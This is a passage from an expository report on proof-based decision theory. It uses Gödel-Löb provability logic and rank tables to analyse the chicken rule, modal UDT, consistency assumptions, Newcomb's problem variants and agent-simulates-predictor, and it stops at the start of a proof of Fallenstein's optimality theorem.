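| 0 | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | true |
| 3 | false | false | false |

□ⁿ⊥ is true at ranks below n and false from rank n on, so ¬□ⁿ⊥ holds exactly at ranks n and higher. At rank 0, PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At rank 1, PA is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent. Neither rank describes the actual numbers, but PA cannot rule either out, so both affect what it can prove.

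A sentence is provable in PA exactly when it is true at every rank, and provable in PA+n exactly when it is true at every rank from n up. This is because PA+n amounts to PA with the extra axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, so it proves φ exactly when PA proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ, and this conditional can fail only at rank n or higher. One can therefore express "PA+n proves φ" in GL as □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ), and so include agents that search for proofs in stronger theories.

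If the truth value of φ is the same from some rank n on, that value is φ's actual truth value. Suppose φ is true from rank n on. Then PA proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ. Since PA is sound, this conditional is true. Its antecedent ¬□ⁿ⊥ is also true, because a sound theory does not prove a contradiction, or prove that it can prove one, and so on. Hence φ is true. If φ is false from rank n on, the same argument shows that ¬φ is true.

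### "I am provable" and "I am not provable"

Let H be a sentence with H ↔ □H (in effect, "I am provable"), and let G be a sentence with G ↔ ¬□G (in effect, "I am not provable"). Arbital works through both examples.

| Rank | □H | H | □G | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | false |
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | true | true | false | true |

H is true at every rank, so PA proves it. Slepnev's puzzle about the program that searches for a proof that it returns 1 has the same form. The logician Leon Henkin asked about such sentences in 1952, and Löb's theorem came from the answer Löb gave three years later.

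G is false at rank 0 and true afterwards. It is therefore true but not provable in PA, while PA+1 proves it. Its negation is true at rank 0 and false at rank 1, so PA does not prove that either. G has the same values as ¬□⊥, which means that PA proves G ↔ ¬□⊥. The sentence that denies its own provability is equivalent to the consistency of PA. One can turn any settled column into a formula in this way, because □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true at rank n and nowhere else. (Arbital's version of this formula is missing the ¬.)

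Both patterns occur in agents. Consider an agent that takes the $5 exactly when PA proves both A = 5 → U = 5 and A = 10 → U = 0, and otherwise takes the $10. PA always proves the first conditional. The $10 note never pays 0, so the second conditional is equivalent to A ≠ 10, and hence to A = 5. The whole definition reduces to

A = 5 ↔ □(A = 5),

which is Henkin's sentence. The agent takes the $5 at every rank. In this simple case, the 5-and-10 problem is the fact that "I am provable" is provable.

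The chocolate agent with the reversed offer behaves more like G. Its definitions are A ↔ □(A → U) and U ↔ ¬A. At rank 0 the □ statement is true, so the agent answers yes and gets no chocolate, which makes A → U false. From rank 1 on, the □ statement is therefore false, so the agent answers no and gets the chocolate. A is thus equivalent to □⊥. Because A is true at rank 0, PA cannot prove that the agent answers no.

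### From a program to a formula

The table needs formulas, but the agents of the previous section are programs that call an oracle. In *From halting oracles to modal logic*, Fallenstein explains how to get from one to the other. Suppose a world returns 10 if the agent takes action 1 and 5 otherwise. The agent is this program:

1. If PA proves "I take action 1 → the world returns 10", take action 1.
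2. Otherwise, if PA proves "I take action 2 → the world returns 10", take action 2.
3. Otherwise, take action 2.

Let a be "the agent takes action 1" and u be "the world returns 10". From the two programs, PA can prove u ↔ a and a ↔ □(a → u). Substituting the first into the second gives a ↔ □(a → a). Since a → a is a tautology, ⊤ is a solution. Solutions are unique, so PA proves that this agent takes action 1.

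In the agent's formula, every reference to an action or an outcome must be inside a □, because the agent can reason about the world but cannot run it. The world's formula may refer to the action directly, because the world does run the agent. In the comments on Slepnev's account of modal UDT, Fallenstein proposes defining a decision theory as a set of formulas of the first kind and a decision problem as a set of formulas of the second kind. Each pairing of a theory with a problem has exactly one solution, which determines what the theory does in that problem.

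### Modal UDT

Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, defined modal UDT in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, which was in circulation by November 2014. There are finitely many actions and outcomes, and the agent ranks the outcomes by preference. It finds all the action-outcome pairs for which PA proves that the action leads to the outcome, and takes the action from the first pair with the best outcome among them. If there are no such pairs, it takes an arbitrary action fixed in advance.

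This gives the same result as the search from best to worst outcome mentioned earlier, which in full is:

1. Go through the outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome, go through the actions in a fixed order. If PA proves "I take this action → this outcome results", take the action and stop.
3. If no check succeeds, take the default action.

To turn this into a formula, one lists every possible combination of answers to the provability questions and notes which action the agent takes for each. As there are finitely many questions, the list is finite. For two actions, a and ¬a, and two outcomes, o and the less desirable ¬o, Slepnev arrives at

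a ↔ □(a → o) ∨ (□(a → ¬o) ∧ ¬□(¬a → o)).

The agent takes action a if a provably leads to the good outcome. It also takes a if a provably leads to the bad outcome and ¬a does not provably lead to the good outcome, because the agent checks a first. In all other cases it takes ¬a, which is also the default.

In the next example, modal UDT chooses between the two notes, and the world is U = 10 ↔ A = 10 and U = 5 ↔ A = 5. To make the setup as unfavourable as possible, the agent checks the $5 note before the $10 note for each outcome and takes the $5 by default. The columns below follow the search order, and the agent acts on the first one that is true. The table was worked out for this report.

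| Rank | □(A = 5 → U = 10) | □(A = 10 → U = 10) | □(A = 5 → U = 5) | □(A = 10 → U = 5) | Note taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | $5 |
| 1 | false | true | true | true | $10 |
| 2 | false | true | true | false | $10 |
| 3 | false | true | true | false | $10 |

At rank 0 every check succeeds, so the agent acts on the first and takes the $5. This makes A = 5 → U = 10 false at rank 0, so the first check fails at every higher rank. The second check always succeeds, because A = 10 → U = 10 follows from the world's code, so the agent never reaches the default action. The values settle at rank 2, and the agent takes the $10.

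PA+1 can prove that this agent takes the $10, but PA cannot, because the agent does not take it at rank 0. The agent also finds no spurious proofs, because the only conditionals true at every rank are the two correct ones.

If the agent checks the $10 note first, the result is the same but the proofs differ. The first check is now □(A = 10 → U = 10), which is true at every rank, so the agent takes the $10 at every rank and PA proves that it does. PA therefore also proves A ≠ 5, and hence A = 5 → U = 10, which is spurious. The agent does not act on this proof, because it has already found a proof that taking the $10 gives U = 10.

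Slepnev first wrote that the design makes spurious conditionals unprovable. Fallenstein objected with this example and suggested instead that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious proofs. Slepnev agreed, and the post now claims only that spurious proofs never lead to a worse outcome than necessary. This applies to problems in which PA can prove what each action leads to, as it can with the two notes.

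The tables soon become tedious to fill in by hand when there are more agents or actions. Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that works out what two agents of this kind do against each other, and Barasz and colleagues used it to check the results in their paper. Fallenstein and Nate Soares later extended the program to modal UDT. On one of the first problems they tried, its answer contradicted their whiteboard proof, and they found a mistake in the proof when they rechecked it.

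## Which consistency assumptions are needed, and what happens when they fail?

If PA is sound, the chicken rule never triggers, because it triggers only if PA proves something false about the agent. Benson-Tilsen and Slepnev both justify the rule this way. Soundness is a strong assumption, however, and Nisan shows that for the comparing agent, the weaker assumption that PA+1 is consistent is enough.

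### Lemma 1

Nisan's Lemma 1 has four parts, all provable in PA. As before, C is the proof action and D is the default action. The formula □□⊥ means that PA+1 is inconsistent.

1. □(A = C) → □⊥
2. □⊥ → A = D
3. □(A = D) → □□⊥
4. ¬□⊥ ∧ □□⊥ → A = C

For part 1, suppose PA proves that the agent takes C. Line 1 of the agent's definition then makes it take D. PA can prove that the proof in question exists, so it can also prove that line 1 applies and that the agent takes D. PA therefore proves a contradiction.

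Part 2 holds because an inconsistent PA proves every sentence, including A = C. Line 1 therefore applies, and the agent takes D.

For part 3, suppose PA proves that the agent takes D. Line 2 then makes the agent take C, unless line 1 applies first. PA can prove that it has a proof of A = D, but it cannot prove that it has no proof of A = C. By part 1, it has no such proof if it is consistent, so PA proves only ¬□⊥ → A = C. Together with A = D, this gives a proof of □⊥, so PA proves its own inconsistency. PA+1 is therefore inconsistent, although PA may still be consistent.

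For part 4, suppose PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. By part 2, PA then proves that the agent takes D. By part 1, it does not prove that the agent takes C. Line 1 therefore fails, so line 2 applies and the agent takes C.

This leaves three cases:

| Case | Ranks | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| PA is inconsistent | 0 | Takes D, by line 1 |
| PA is consistent, PA+1 is not | 1 | Takes C, by line 2 |
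| PA+1 is consistent | 2 and higher | Decides by lines 3 and 4 |

The payoffs affect the choice only in the third case. In that case, if C yields a and D yields b, and PA can prove this from the world's code, the agent takes C exactly when a > b.

If PA is sound, the third case is the actual one, but anything PA proves about the agent must hold in all three cases. For example, PA cannot prove A = C, because it is false in the first case, or A = D, because it is false in the second.

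### Why consistency protects only the action checked first

Parts 1 and 3 differ because the agent checks one action before the other. It first checks whether PA proves that it does not take D. If so, the agent takes D, and PA can prove this by verifying the proof. The second check matters only if the first finds no proof, and PA cannot prove that a search for proofs finds none. The consistency of PA therefore rules out a mistaken prediction about the first action but not about the second.

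This is why Slepnev changed "inconsistent" to "unsound" in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, as mentioned earlier. He had to rule out a proof in his formal system, S, that the agent does not take one box in Newcomb's problem. Given such a proof, the chicken rule would make the agent take one box, and Slepnev at first concluded that S would be inconsistent.

A reader asked what happens if the agent first checks whether S proves that it does not take both boxes. For S to be inconsistent, it would also have to prove that the agent takes one box. It would then have to prove that the first check fails, and therefore that S itself is consistent. So it follows only that S has proved something false. If the agent had checked the one-box action first, "inconsistent" would have been correct for that action, but the same difficulty would have arisen for taking both boxes.

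The mistake is easy to make. Another comment on the post proves the equivalent of part 1 for the first action and claims that the proof extends to the second and later actions. A reader who tried this for two actions could show only that S plus the consistency of S would be inconsistent, and the commenter agreed that the proof had a gap. The reader did not know how to handle more than two actions.

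### One level for each action

The rank table shows which consistency assumptions are needed, and what happens when they fail, for an agent that goes through actions 1 to n in order and takes the first action i for which PA proves A ≠ i. The table for three actions is worked out here, not taken from a source.

| Rank | □(A ≠ 1) | □(A ≠ 2) | □(A ≠ 3) | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | 1 |
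| 1 | false | true | true | 2 |
| 2 | false | false | true | 3 |
| 3 | false | false | false | the rule does not apply |

At rank 0 every □ statement is true, so the agent takes action 1. This makes A ≠ 1 false at rank 0 and □(A ≠ 1) false at every higher rank. At rank 1 the agent therefore takes action 2, which makes □(A ≠ 2) false from rank 2 on, and so on. After n ranks the agent has taken every action once, and the rule no longer applies. This holds whatever the rest of the agent's program does.

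With n actions, the chicken rule applies at ranks 0 to n−1 and at no others. It therefore applies in reality if and only if □ⁿ⊥ is true, which means that PA+(n−1) is inconsistent. To rule this out, we must assume that PA+1 is consistent if there are two actions, as in Lemma 1, and that PA+9 is consistent if there are ten.

Modal UDT needs similar assumptions, although it has no separate chicken rule. Suppose that PA can prove what each action leads to, and that at least one action leads to the best outcome on the agent's list. At a low rank, the agent may take a worse action because PA "proves" at that rank that the action leads to the best outcome. Once the agent has taken the action at one rank, this claim is false at that rank, so the agent cannot make the same mistake at a higher rank. There are at most n−1 worse actions, so the agent gets the best outcome from rank n−1 on at the latest.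 In the table for the two notes, it took the $10 from rank 1 on, so the consistency of PA was enough. If no action leads to the best outcome on the list, modal UDT may need all n levels, like an agent with the chicken rule.

### An agent that takes $5 over $10

Let T be PA with the extra axiom □⊥, "PA is inconsistent", the earlier example of a theory that is consistent but unsound.

A consistent theory T can prove that a contradiction is provable, meaning that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. As *A Theory That Proves Its Own Inconsistency* (2024) points out, T also proves, for each standard natural number, that this number does not encode such a proof. The two claims are compatible because T never identifies the number. In a structure that satisfies T's axioms, it is a *nonstandard* number, larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the other standard numbers.

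Now let the comparing agent search for proofs in T instead of PA:

1. T proves that PA is inconsistent, since this is an axiom.
2. Every proof in PA is also a proof in T, so T proves that T is inconsistent.
3. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so T proves that T proves A = C.
4. T therefore proves that line 1 of the agent's definition applies, and hence that A = D.
5. In fact T is consistent, so it does not also prove A = C. Line 1 does not apply, line 2 does, and the agent takes C.

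This argument doesn't depend on the payoffs, so the agent takes C even if C is the $5 note and D is the $10 note. The next table, also worked out for this report, compares this agent with one that uses PA in the same problem.

| Rank | Note taken by the agent using PA | Note taken by the agent using T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $10 |
| 1 | $5 | $5 |
| 2 | $10 | $5 |
| 3 | $10 | $5 |

T's extra axiom □⊥ is true only at rank 0, so T proves exactly what holds at rank 0. The agent takes the $10 at that rank, so T proves that it does, and the chicken rule makes it take the $5 at every higher rank. If the agent uses PA instead, the chicken rule stops making it take the $5 at rank 2, because PA proves only what holds at every rank, including rank 1, where the agent takes the $5.

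More generally, if the theory has the false axiom □ᵏ⊥ and the agent has more than k actions, the agent always takes the (k+1)th action in its checking order. But modal UDT would take the $10 even if it used T, because with these two notes it only needs a consistent theory.

A theory can also satisfy Lemma 1's condition and still lead the agent to the worse action by proving something false about the payoffs. Let the theory be PA plus the axiom □□⊥, which means that PA+1 is inconsistent. This axiom is true at ranks 0 and 1, and the agent takes D at one of these ranks and C at the other. The theory therefore proves neither A = C nor A = D, and the chicken rule does not apply. Now suppose C pays 10 if PA+1 is inconsistent and 0 otherwise, while D pays 5. The theory proves that C pays 10 and D pays 5, so the agent takes C and gets 0, because PA+1 is in fact consistent. Lemma 1's condition prevents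 the chicken rule from overriding the payoffs, but it does not ensure that what the agent proves about the payoffs is true. That requires the theory to be sound, at least for statements of this kind.

### When do the assumptions hold?

If PA is sound, ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true for every n, and the chicken rule never applies, however many actions the agent has. Full soundness isn't needed; it is enough that PA proves no false sentence of the form □φ. For example, if □□⊥ were true, PA would prove □⊥, so □⊥ would be true and PA would prove ⊥. The same step can be repeated to remove any number of boxes.

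Mathematicians ordinarily take it for granted that PA is sound, meaning that its theorems are true of the *standard* natural numbers, and ZFC, the usual axiom system for set theory, proves that it is. *A Theory That Proves Its Own Inconsistency* discusses a question by the mathematician John Baez about what the standard natural numbers are. ZFC can define them and prove that only one structure meets the definition. But if ZFC is consistent, it has models in which the structure that meets the definition contains nonstandard numbers. Baez's question is more about what "sound" means than about whether PA might prove something false.

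The agent cannot prove these assumptions in its own theory. The table below lists, for the comparing agent and the two notes, the first theory in the sequence PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on that proves each statement. All the statements are true if PA is sound. The entries are worked out here from the ranks at which each statement holds.

| Statement | First theory that proves it |
|---|---|
| The $10 note pays 10 if taken, and the $5 note pays 5 | PA |
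| PA does not prove that the agent takes C | PA+1 |
| PA does not prove that the agent takes D | PA+2 |
| The chicken rule never applies | PA+2 |
| The agent takes the $10 (if C is the $10) | PA+1 |
| The agent takes the $10 (if D is the $10) | PA+2 |

The agent needs only the first of these statements to compare the notes. The others describe what it can prove or what it will do, and are available only to someone reasoning in a stronger theory. The last two rows differ because the chicken rule makes the agent take C at rank 1. If C is the $10 note, the agent therefore takes the $10 at every rank except 0.

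A long exchange in the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* shows how easy it is to confuse the two points of view. A reader argued that Slepnev's proof undermines itself. The proof concludes that the agent takes one box, and a system that contains PA and proves this also proves that the agent does not take both boxes. If the agent used that system, the chicken rule would make it take both, so the system would be unsound. The reader therefore asked why anyone should trust the proof.

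The answer was that we analyse the agent in a different system from the one it uses. If the agent uses PA, the proof can probably be carried out in something like ZFC. The agent would work just as well with ZFC, but then the proof would have to assume that ZFC is sound. One participant added that the algorithm already needs a halting oracle, so assuming that PA is sound is not a further problem.

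### What a stronger theory buys

Suppose an agent with n actions searches for proofs in PA+m instead of PA. At ranks 0 to m, PA+m is inconsistent and proves everything, so the agent takes action 1. Each of the other n−1 actions then takes up one more rank. The chicken rule therefore stops applying at rank m+n, and the agent needs ¬□ᵐ⁺ⁿ⊥. With two actions and PA+1, for example, it needs PA+2 to be consistent. Raising m by one also raises the requirement by one level, so no PA+m lets the agent prove that its own chicken rule does not apply.

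An agent that uses a stronger theory can prove that searches in weaker theories fail, which is why PrudentBot, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, carries out part of its search in PA+1. A stronger theory can also help when there is no other agent. In the world described earlier, action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and action 2 yields 5. An agent that searches for a proof in PA that action 1 yields 10 gets 5. If it searches in PA+1, it finds the proof at once, takes action 1 and gets 10. But if the payoff of action 1 depends on the consistency of PA+1 instead, this agent gets 5 and needs PA+2 to get 10.

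In his doctoral thesis, Alan Turing studied how much one can prove by adding consistency axioms one after another. His question matters for these agents because "PA has no proof of φ" means that a certain search program runs forever. *What Alan T. did for his PhD* (2011) explains a construction that seems to settle every such question. For any program M that runs forever, there is a way of listing the consistency axioms such that the resulting theory, with one further axiom stating that it is consistent, proves that M runs forever.

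The construction puts M into the program that lists the axioms. If M halts, that program adds an axiom stating that the whole theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the theory would then be inconsistent. So if the theory is consistent, M never halts, which is how the further axiom yields the result. But an inconsistent theory proves everything, so the theory would prove that M runs forever even if M halts. An agent could therefore rely on such a theory only if it already knew that M never halts.

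## Does the procedure take one box in Newcomb's problem?

The agent takes one box if the predictor's output is, by definition, the agent's own output. If the predictor instead has to find a proof of what the same agent will do, box 2 is empty whatever the agent chooses.

### The perfect predictor

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev writes Newcomb's problem as a short program. The agent A returns 1 to take only box 2, or returns 2 to take both boxes.

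1. Put $1,000 in box 1. Run A, and put $1,000,000 in box 2 if it returns 1 and nothing if it returns 2.
2. Run A again. Pay out box 2 if it returns 1, and both boxes if it returns 2.

Slepnev's first lemma is that PA proves A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 → U = 1,000. Both follow from the program above, whatever A's code is. If A returns 1, step 1 puts $1,000,000 in box 2 and step 2 pays it out. If A returns 2, step 1 leaves box 2 empty and step 2 pays out the $1,000 in box 1.

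The second lemma is that PA proves no other payoff for either action. As with the $5 and $10 notes, if PA proved a second payoff for an action, it would also prove that the agent does not take that action, and the chicken rule would make the agent take it. If PA is sound, this cannot happen, so the agent compares 1,000,000 with 1,000, takes one box and gets $1,000,000. PA proves the first lemma but not the second, which states that certain proofs do not exist.

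Nisan's Proposition 2 covers the comparing agent in every problem of this kind. Suppose the agent receives a if it takes C and b if it takes D, where a and b are fixed numbers. If PA+1 is consistent, the agent takes C if and only if a > b.

Nisan's Lemma 1 shows that the chicken rule does not apply, so the agent takes C exactly when line 3 of its definition applies. If a > b, line 3 applies because PA proves both payoffs from the world's code. Conversely, suppose line 3 applies because PA proves payoffs a′ for C and b′ for D, with a′ > b′. If a′ differed from a, PA would prove two payoffs for C and therefore prove A = D, which is impossible if PA+1 is consistent. If b′ differed from b, PA would prove A = C, which is also impossible. Therefore a′ = a and b′ = b, so a > b.

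The comparing agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem whether one-boxing plays the role of C or D, just as it takes the $10 note in either role.

Both arguments assume that PA can prove that two different payoffs are unequal. It can do this for fractions, but *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* points out that no general method decides whether two real numbers are equal, even with an oracle. The post instead proposes an agent that looks for lower bounds. It spends a fixed time collecting proofs of the form "if I take this action, I get at least u", then takes the action with the highest u. Given enough time, it proves that taking one box pays at least $1,000,000. If the theory is sound, the action it takes pays at least as much as the highest bound, so it takes one box, because no other action pays that much.

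This agent needs no chicken rule, but it must use only lower bounds. A reader suggested that the agent wait until it has upper and lower bounds that separate the actions. The post's author replied that such an agent might first prove that it does not take one box, then conclude that taking one box pays exactly 0, and take both.

### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist objects that the contents of box 2 are already fixed, so taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more. In Slepnev's program, this argument amounts to changing what A returns in step 2 without changing what it returned in step 1.

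The provability agent cannot separate the prediction from the choice. A is one function and returns one value, so "A = 2" determines both what the predictor put in box 2 and what the agent takes. A causal decision theorist can accept Slepnev's proof and still think the agent should take both boxes, because agents who take one box leave richer only because the predictor offered them more, and they still leave $1,000 behind. The dispute is about what "if the agent took both boxes" should mean, and the program builds in one reading by calling the same function for the prediction and the choice.

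A reader of Slepnev's post pointed out that in the original story, the agent's deliberation and the predictor's model of it are two separate routines, and none of the proofs work unless one can verify that the routines match. Their code may differ, but PA must prove that their outputs agree, so it is not enough for the predictor to be right. In the slides, Slepnev assumes this agreement by writing P ↔ A.

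### A predictor that relies on proof

Now let the predictor search for a PA proof that the agent takes one box, and fill box 2 if and only if there is one:

box 2 is full ↔ □(the agent takes one box)

If PA is sound, this predictor never fills box 2 for an agent that takes both boxes. Its only possible mistake is then to leave box 2 empty for an agent that takes one box but cannot be proved to do so. A program that always returns 1 gets $1,000,000, because there is a short proof in PA that it returns 1.

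The comparing agent does much worse. The following tables were worked out for this report. At each rank, box 2 is full if the agent takes one box at all lower ranks. The third column gives the line of the agent's definition that applies. Lines 1 and 2 are the chicken rule, line 3 compares payoffs, and line 4 is the default.

In the first table, taking both boxes is the default action and taking one box is the proof action.

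| Rank | Box 2 | Line | Boxes taken | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | full | 1 | both | $1,001,000 |
| 1 | empty | 2 | one | $0 |
| 2 | empty | 4 | both | $1,000 |
| 3 | empty | 4 | both | $1,000 |

At rank 0, box 2 is full, and line 1 makes the agent take both boxes. Box 2 is therefore empty at every higher rank. At rank 1, line 2 makes the agent take one box, so it gets nothing. From rank 2 on, the chicken rule no longer applies. Line 3 applies only if there is a proof that one box pays more, and the first two rows rule out such a proof. The agent therefore takes both boxes by default and gets $1,000.

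In the second table, the default is to take one box.

| Rank | Box 2 | Line | Boxes taken | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | full | 1 | one | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | full | 2 | both | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | empty | 3 | both | $1,000 |
| 3 | empty | 4 | one | $0 |
| 4 | empty | 4 | one | $0 |

Box 2 is full at ranks 0 and 1. The agent takes one box at rank 0 and gets $1,000,000, then takes both at rank 1 and gets $1,001,000. Line 3 therefore applies at rank 2, because "both boxes pay $1,001,000 and one box pays $1,000,000" is true at all lower ranks. The agent takes both boxes again, but box 2 is empty because the agent took both at rank 1, so it gets only $1,000. From rank 3 on, line 3 fails because taking both boxes does not have the same payoff at all lower ranks. The agent then takes one box by default and gets $0.

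The agent gets $1,000 or $0, depending on which action its designer chose as the default, while a program that always takes one box gets $1,000,000.

This happens because of the chicken rule, which protects the agent from spurious proofs by ensuring that PA cannot prove what the agent will do. The predictor fills box 2 only if PA can prove that the agent will take one box, so box 2 is empty before the agent has compared any payoffs. The agent can then get at most the $1,000 in box 1, and it gets that only if its default is to take both boxes. If its default is to take one box, it would need a proof that taking both pays more. PA cannot prove that box 2 is empty, so it cannot prove the payoff of either action.

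Dropping the separate chicken rule does not help modal UDT. The agent first looks for an action that provably yields $1,001,000. If PA proved that the agent takes one box, it would also prove "if I take both boxes, I get $1,001,000", since the premise would be provably false. The agent would then take both. A rank-by-rank check shows that with the search order in Slepnev's slides, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. If it checks "both boxes" first for each outcome and continues its search down to $0, it takes one box and gets nothing, because "if I take one box, I get $0" is then the only conditional on its list that PA proves.

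A predictor with a stronger theory does not help either. In the second table the agent takes one box at every rank from 3 up, so PA+3 proves that it does. But if the predictor uses PA+3, box 2 is full at ranks 0 to 3, the agent takes both boxes at ranks 1 to 4, and proving that it takes one box requires PA+5. For every n, a predictor that uses PA+n leaves box 2 empty, and the comparing agent gets the same $1,000 or $0 as before.

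A much simpler agent does get the $1,000,000. It takes one box if and only if PA proves "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000", and it ignores what taking both boxes would pay. Suppose PA proves that this agent takes one box. Then PA also proves that the predictor finds that proof and fills box 2, so PA proves the conditional and the agent takes one box. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent takes one box, and the predictor fills box 2.

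The drawback is that the designer has chosen the desired result in advance, so the agent would take only box 2 even if box 1 held $2,000,000. A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post raised the same concern about games between players with different programs. The solutions known at the time worked only because they favoured one outcome from the start.

### When the agent can work out the prediction

An agent can also do badly because it knows too much about the predictor. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. A human plays against a UDT agent that is very good at prediction. The human expects the agent to foresee a 9 and respond with a 1, so the human writes 9. The agent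 does foresee it and writes 1. The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1, although the human could not predict the agent in any detail. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent.

The version of this for Newcomb's problem is called *agent simulates predictor*. The predictor has limited computing power but reasons well about the agent in general terms, and the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. Slepnev posted the problem on LessWrong in 2011 and credited the idea to the AI researcher Gary Drescher. According to Drescher, an agent that can compute the prediction doesn't regard it as depending on its own choice. The agent then reasons like a causal decision theorist, takes both boxes, as predicted, and gets $1,000.

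*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post by the LessWrong user orthonormal, compares two cases in which one side has the stronger theory (ZFC rather than PA) and the other has more computing power. In both cases, the agent searches like modal UDT, from $1,001,000 down to $0.

In the first case, the agent searches ZFC proofs up to a length N, and the predictor searches all PA proofs. The agent's search is finite, so a PA proof can go through every step of it and show what the agent does. ZFC can prove this in a few steps and can also prove that PA is sound, so it proves that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. The predictor is therefore perfect from the agent's point of view. The agent finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000, takes one box and gets the money.

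This agent succeeds against a predictor that uses PA, as in the tables above, because a proof in PA can trace the agent's limited search to the end, but not an oracle's unlimited search.

In the second case, the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length N, and the agent searches all PA proofs. Now the predictor's search is finite, so PA can prove what is in box 2:

- If box 2 is full, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, so the agent takes both.
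- If box 2 is empty, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,000 and finds nothing better, so the agent again takes both.

This argument is short enough for the predictor to find in ZFC. The predictor therefore predicts that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves box 2 empty and the agent gets $1,000.

The agent in the second case can predict everything the predictor does, but it cannot prove that the predictor's reasoning is reliable. A comment on the post suggests that taking both boxes may therefore be right. PA does not prove that ZFC is consistent, so as far as the agent can prove, the predictor might be wrong. The commenter still finds it worrying that PA proves "if I take one box, I get $0" but not "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000". Both conditionals are true, because the agent takes both boxes.

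These results do not depend on the limit N. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* obtains the same results with oracles. Its setting is PA plus every true statement of the form "all numbers pass this check", where a program can carry out the check for each number. One of these statements is that PA is consistent.

The problem can arise even when the predictor's theory is no stronger than the agent's. In an example from *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, an agent that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements gets a reward for taking $10 and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take $5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, and the agent can look them up, so it treats the prediction as a fixed number. On the rare occasions when the agent acts at random to learn what happens, the prediction does not change with the action.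 The agent therefore learns that taking $10 pays more, takes it almost every time, and misses the larger reward.

One proposed solution is for the agent to decide early, using only a small part of its computing power, so that a weaker predictor can follow its reasoning. The agent would have to recognize that working out the prediction loses it the $1,000,000, and ignore the prediction even if it already knows it. The agents described here have no step that could do this, because they act on the best proof they find, however much computation it took to find.

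### Is the problem fair?

No decision theory can do well in every problem, because a problem can punish agents for using that theory. A common reply is that a fair problem must reward agents only for what they decide, not how they decide it. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor meets this standard, since the prediction depends only on the decision. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, Chris Leong (2019) doubts that the version with a weaker predictor is fair, because that predictor can be right only about sufficiently simple agents.

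A program that immediately returns 1 gets $1,000,000 in this problem, while one that returns 1 after a computation the predictor cannot follow may get nothing. The payoff therefore depends on more than the action, so the problem is not extensional. It is also not extensional when the predictor relies on PA proofs.

One reply to Leong agrees that the agent-simulates-predictor problem doesn't seem fair. Its author had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT: single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. Agent simulates predictor doesn't translate into any of these classes, but none of them includes ordinary programs without oracles, and the author had not found a fair class that does.

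Another commenter, who claims to have invented the number game, asked why anyone would define fairness to exclude the problem, since it resembles real bargaining and a decision theory might solve it without doing worse elsewhere. Leong at first suspected that solving it would make a theory do worse on other problems. The commenter answered that if one theory does well on problems of this kind and another does well on the rest, an agent could work out which kind it faces and use the appropriate theory. For the agents in this section, however, working that out may already take more computation than the predictor can follow.

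A third reply makes the problem fair by repeating it many times. The predictor learns from the agent's earlier choices, and the agent can see how those choices turned out. After enough rounds, the predictor's predictions match the agent's policy, such as always taking one box, regardless of the agent's source code. But an agent that faces the problem only once has no past choices for the predictor to learn from.

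## For which problems is a single agent guaranteed the best outcome?

Modal UDT gets the best available outcome whenever the outcome depends only on its action, provided that it searches for proofs in a theory strong enough for the problem. If the outcome also depends on what PA can prove about the agent, modal UDT can fail no matter how many consistency axioms its theory includes.

### Extensional problems

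Fallenstein represents a *modal decision problem* as a set of formulas, one for each outcome, and a *modal decision theory* as a set of formulas, one for each action. GL must prove that exactly one formula in each set is true. The theory's references must all be inside □, but the problem's need not be.

A problem is *provably extensional* if GL proves that agents who take the same action get the same outcome. Suppose there are two actions. Let a and b state that two agents take action 1, and let P(a) and P(b) state that they get a particular outcome. The condition is then, for each outcome,

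GL ⊢ (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

This always holds if the actions occur only outside □, as in the choice between the two notes. It can fail if an action occurs inside □. For example, the proof-based Newcomb predictor fills box 2 for a program that always takes one box, but not for a comparing agent that takes one box by default.

*A primer on provability logic* explains that GL lets us replace a formula with a provably equivalent one, even inside □. Two agents that provably take the same action therefore get the same outcome in every modal decision problem. Extensionality also requires the outcomes to match when the agents take the same action but PA cannot prove that they do.

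In the rank table, an extensional problem has a fixed payoff for each action at each rank, regardless of what the agent does at other ranks. These payoffs may change from one rank to the next. For example, if action 1 pays 10 when PA is consistent and 0 when it is not, then it pays 0 at rank 0 and 10 at every higher rank.

### The optimality theorem

Fallenstein's theorem, in its simplified form, states that for every provably extensional problem there is a number n such that modal UDT, when it searches for proofs in PA+n, gets the best outcome any agent can get. Like the results above, the theorem assumes that PA is sound.

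The proof relies on closed formulas, which are formulas without letters. Each of them keeps the same truth value from some rank on. Since PA+n proves whatever holds at all ranks from n up, it proves either the formula or its negation if n is large enough. The argument is as follows:

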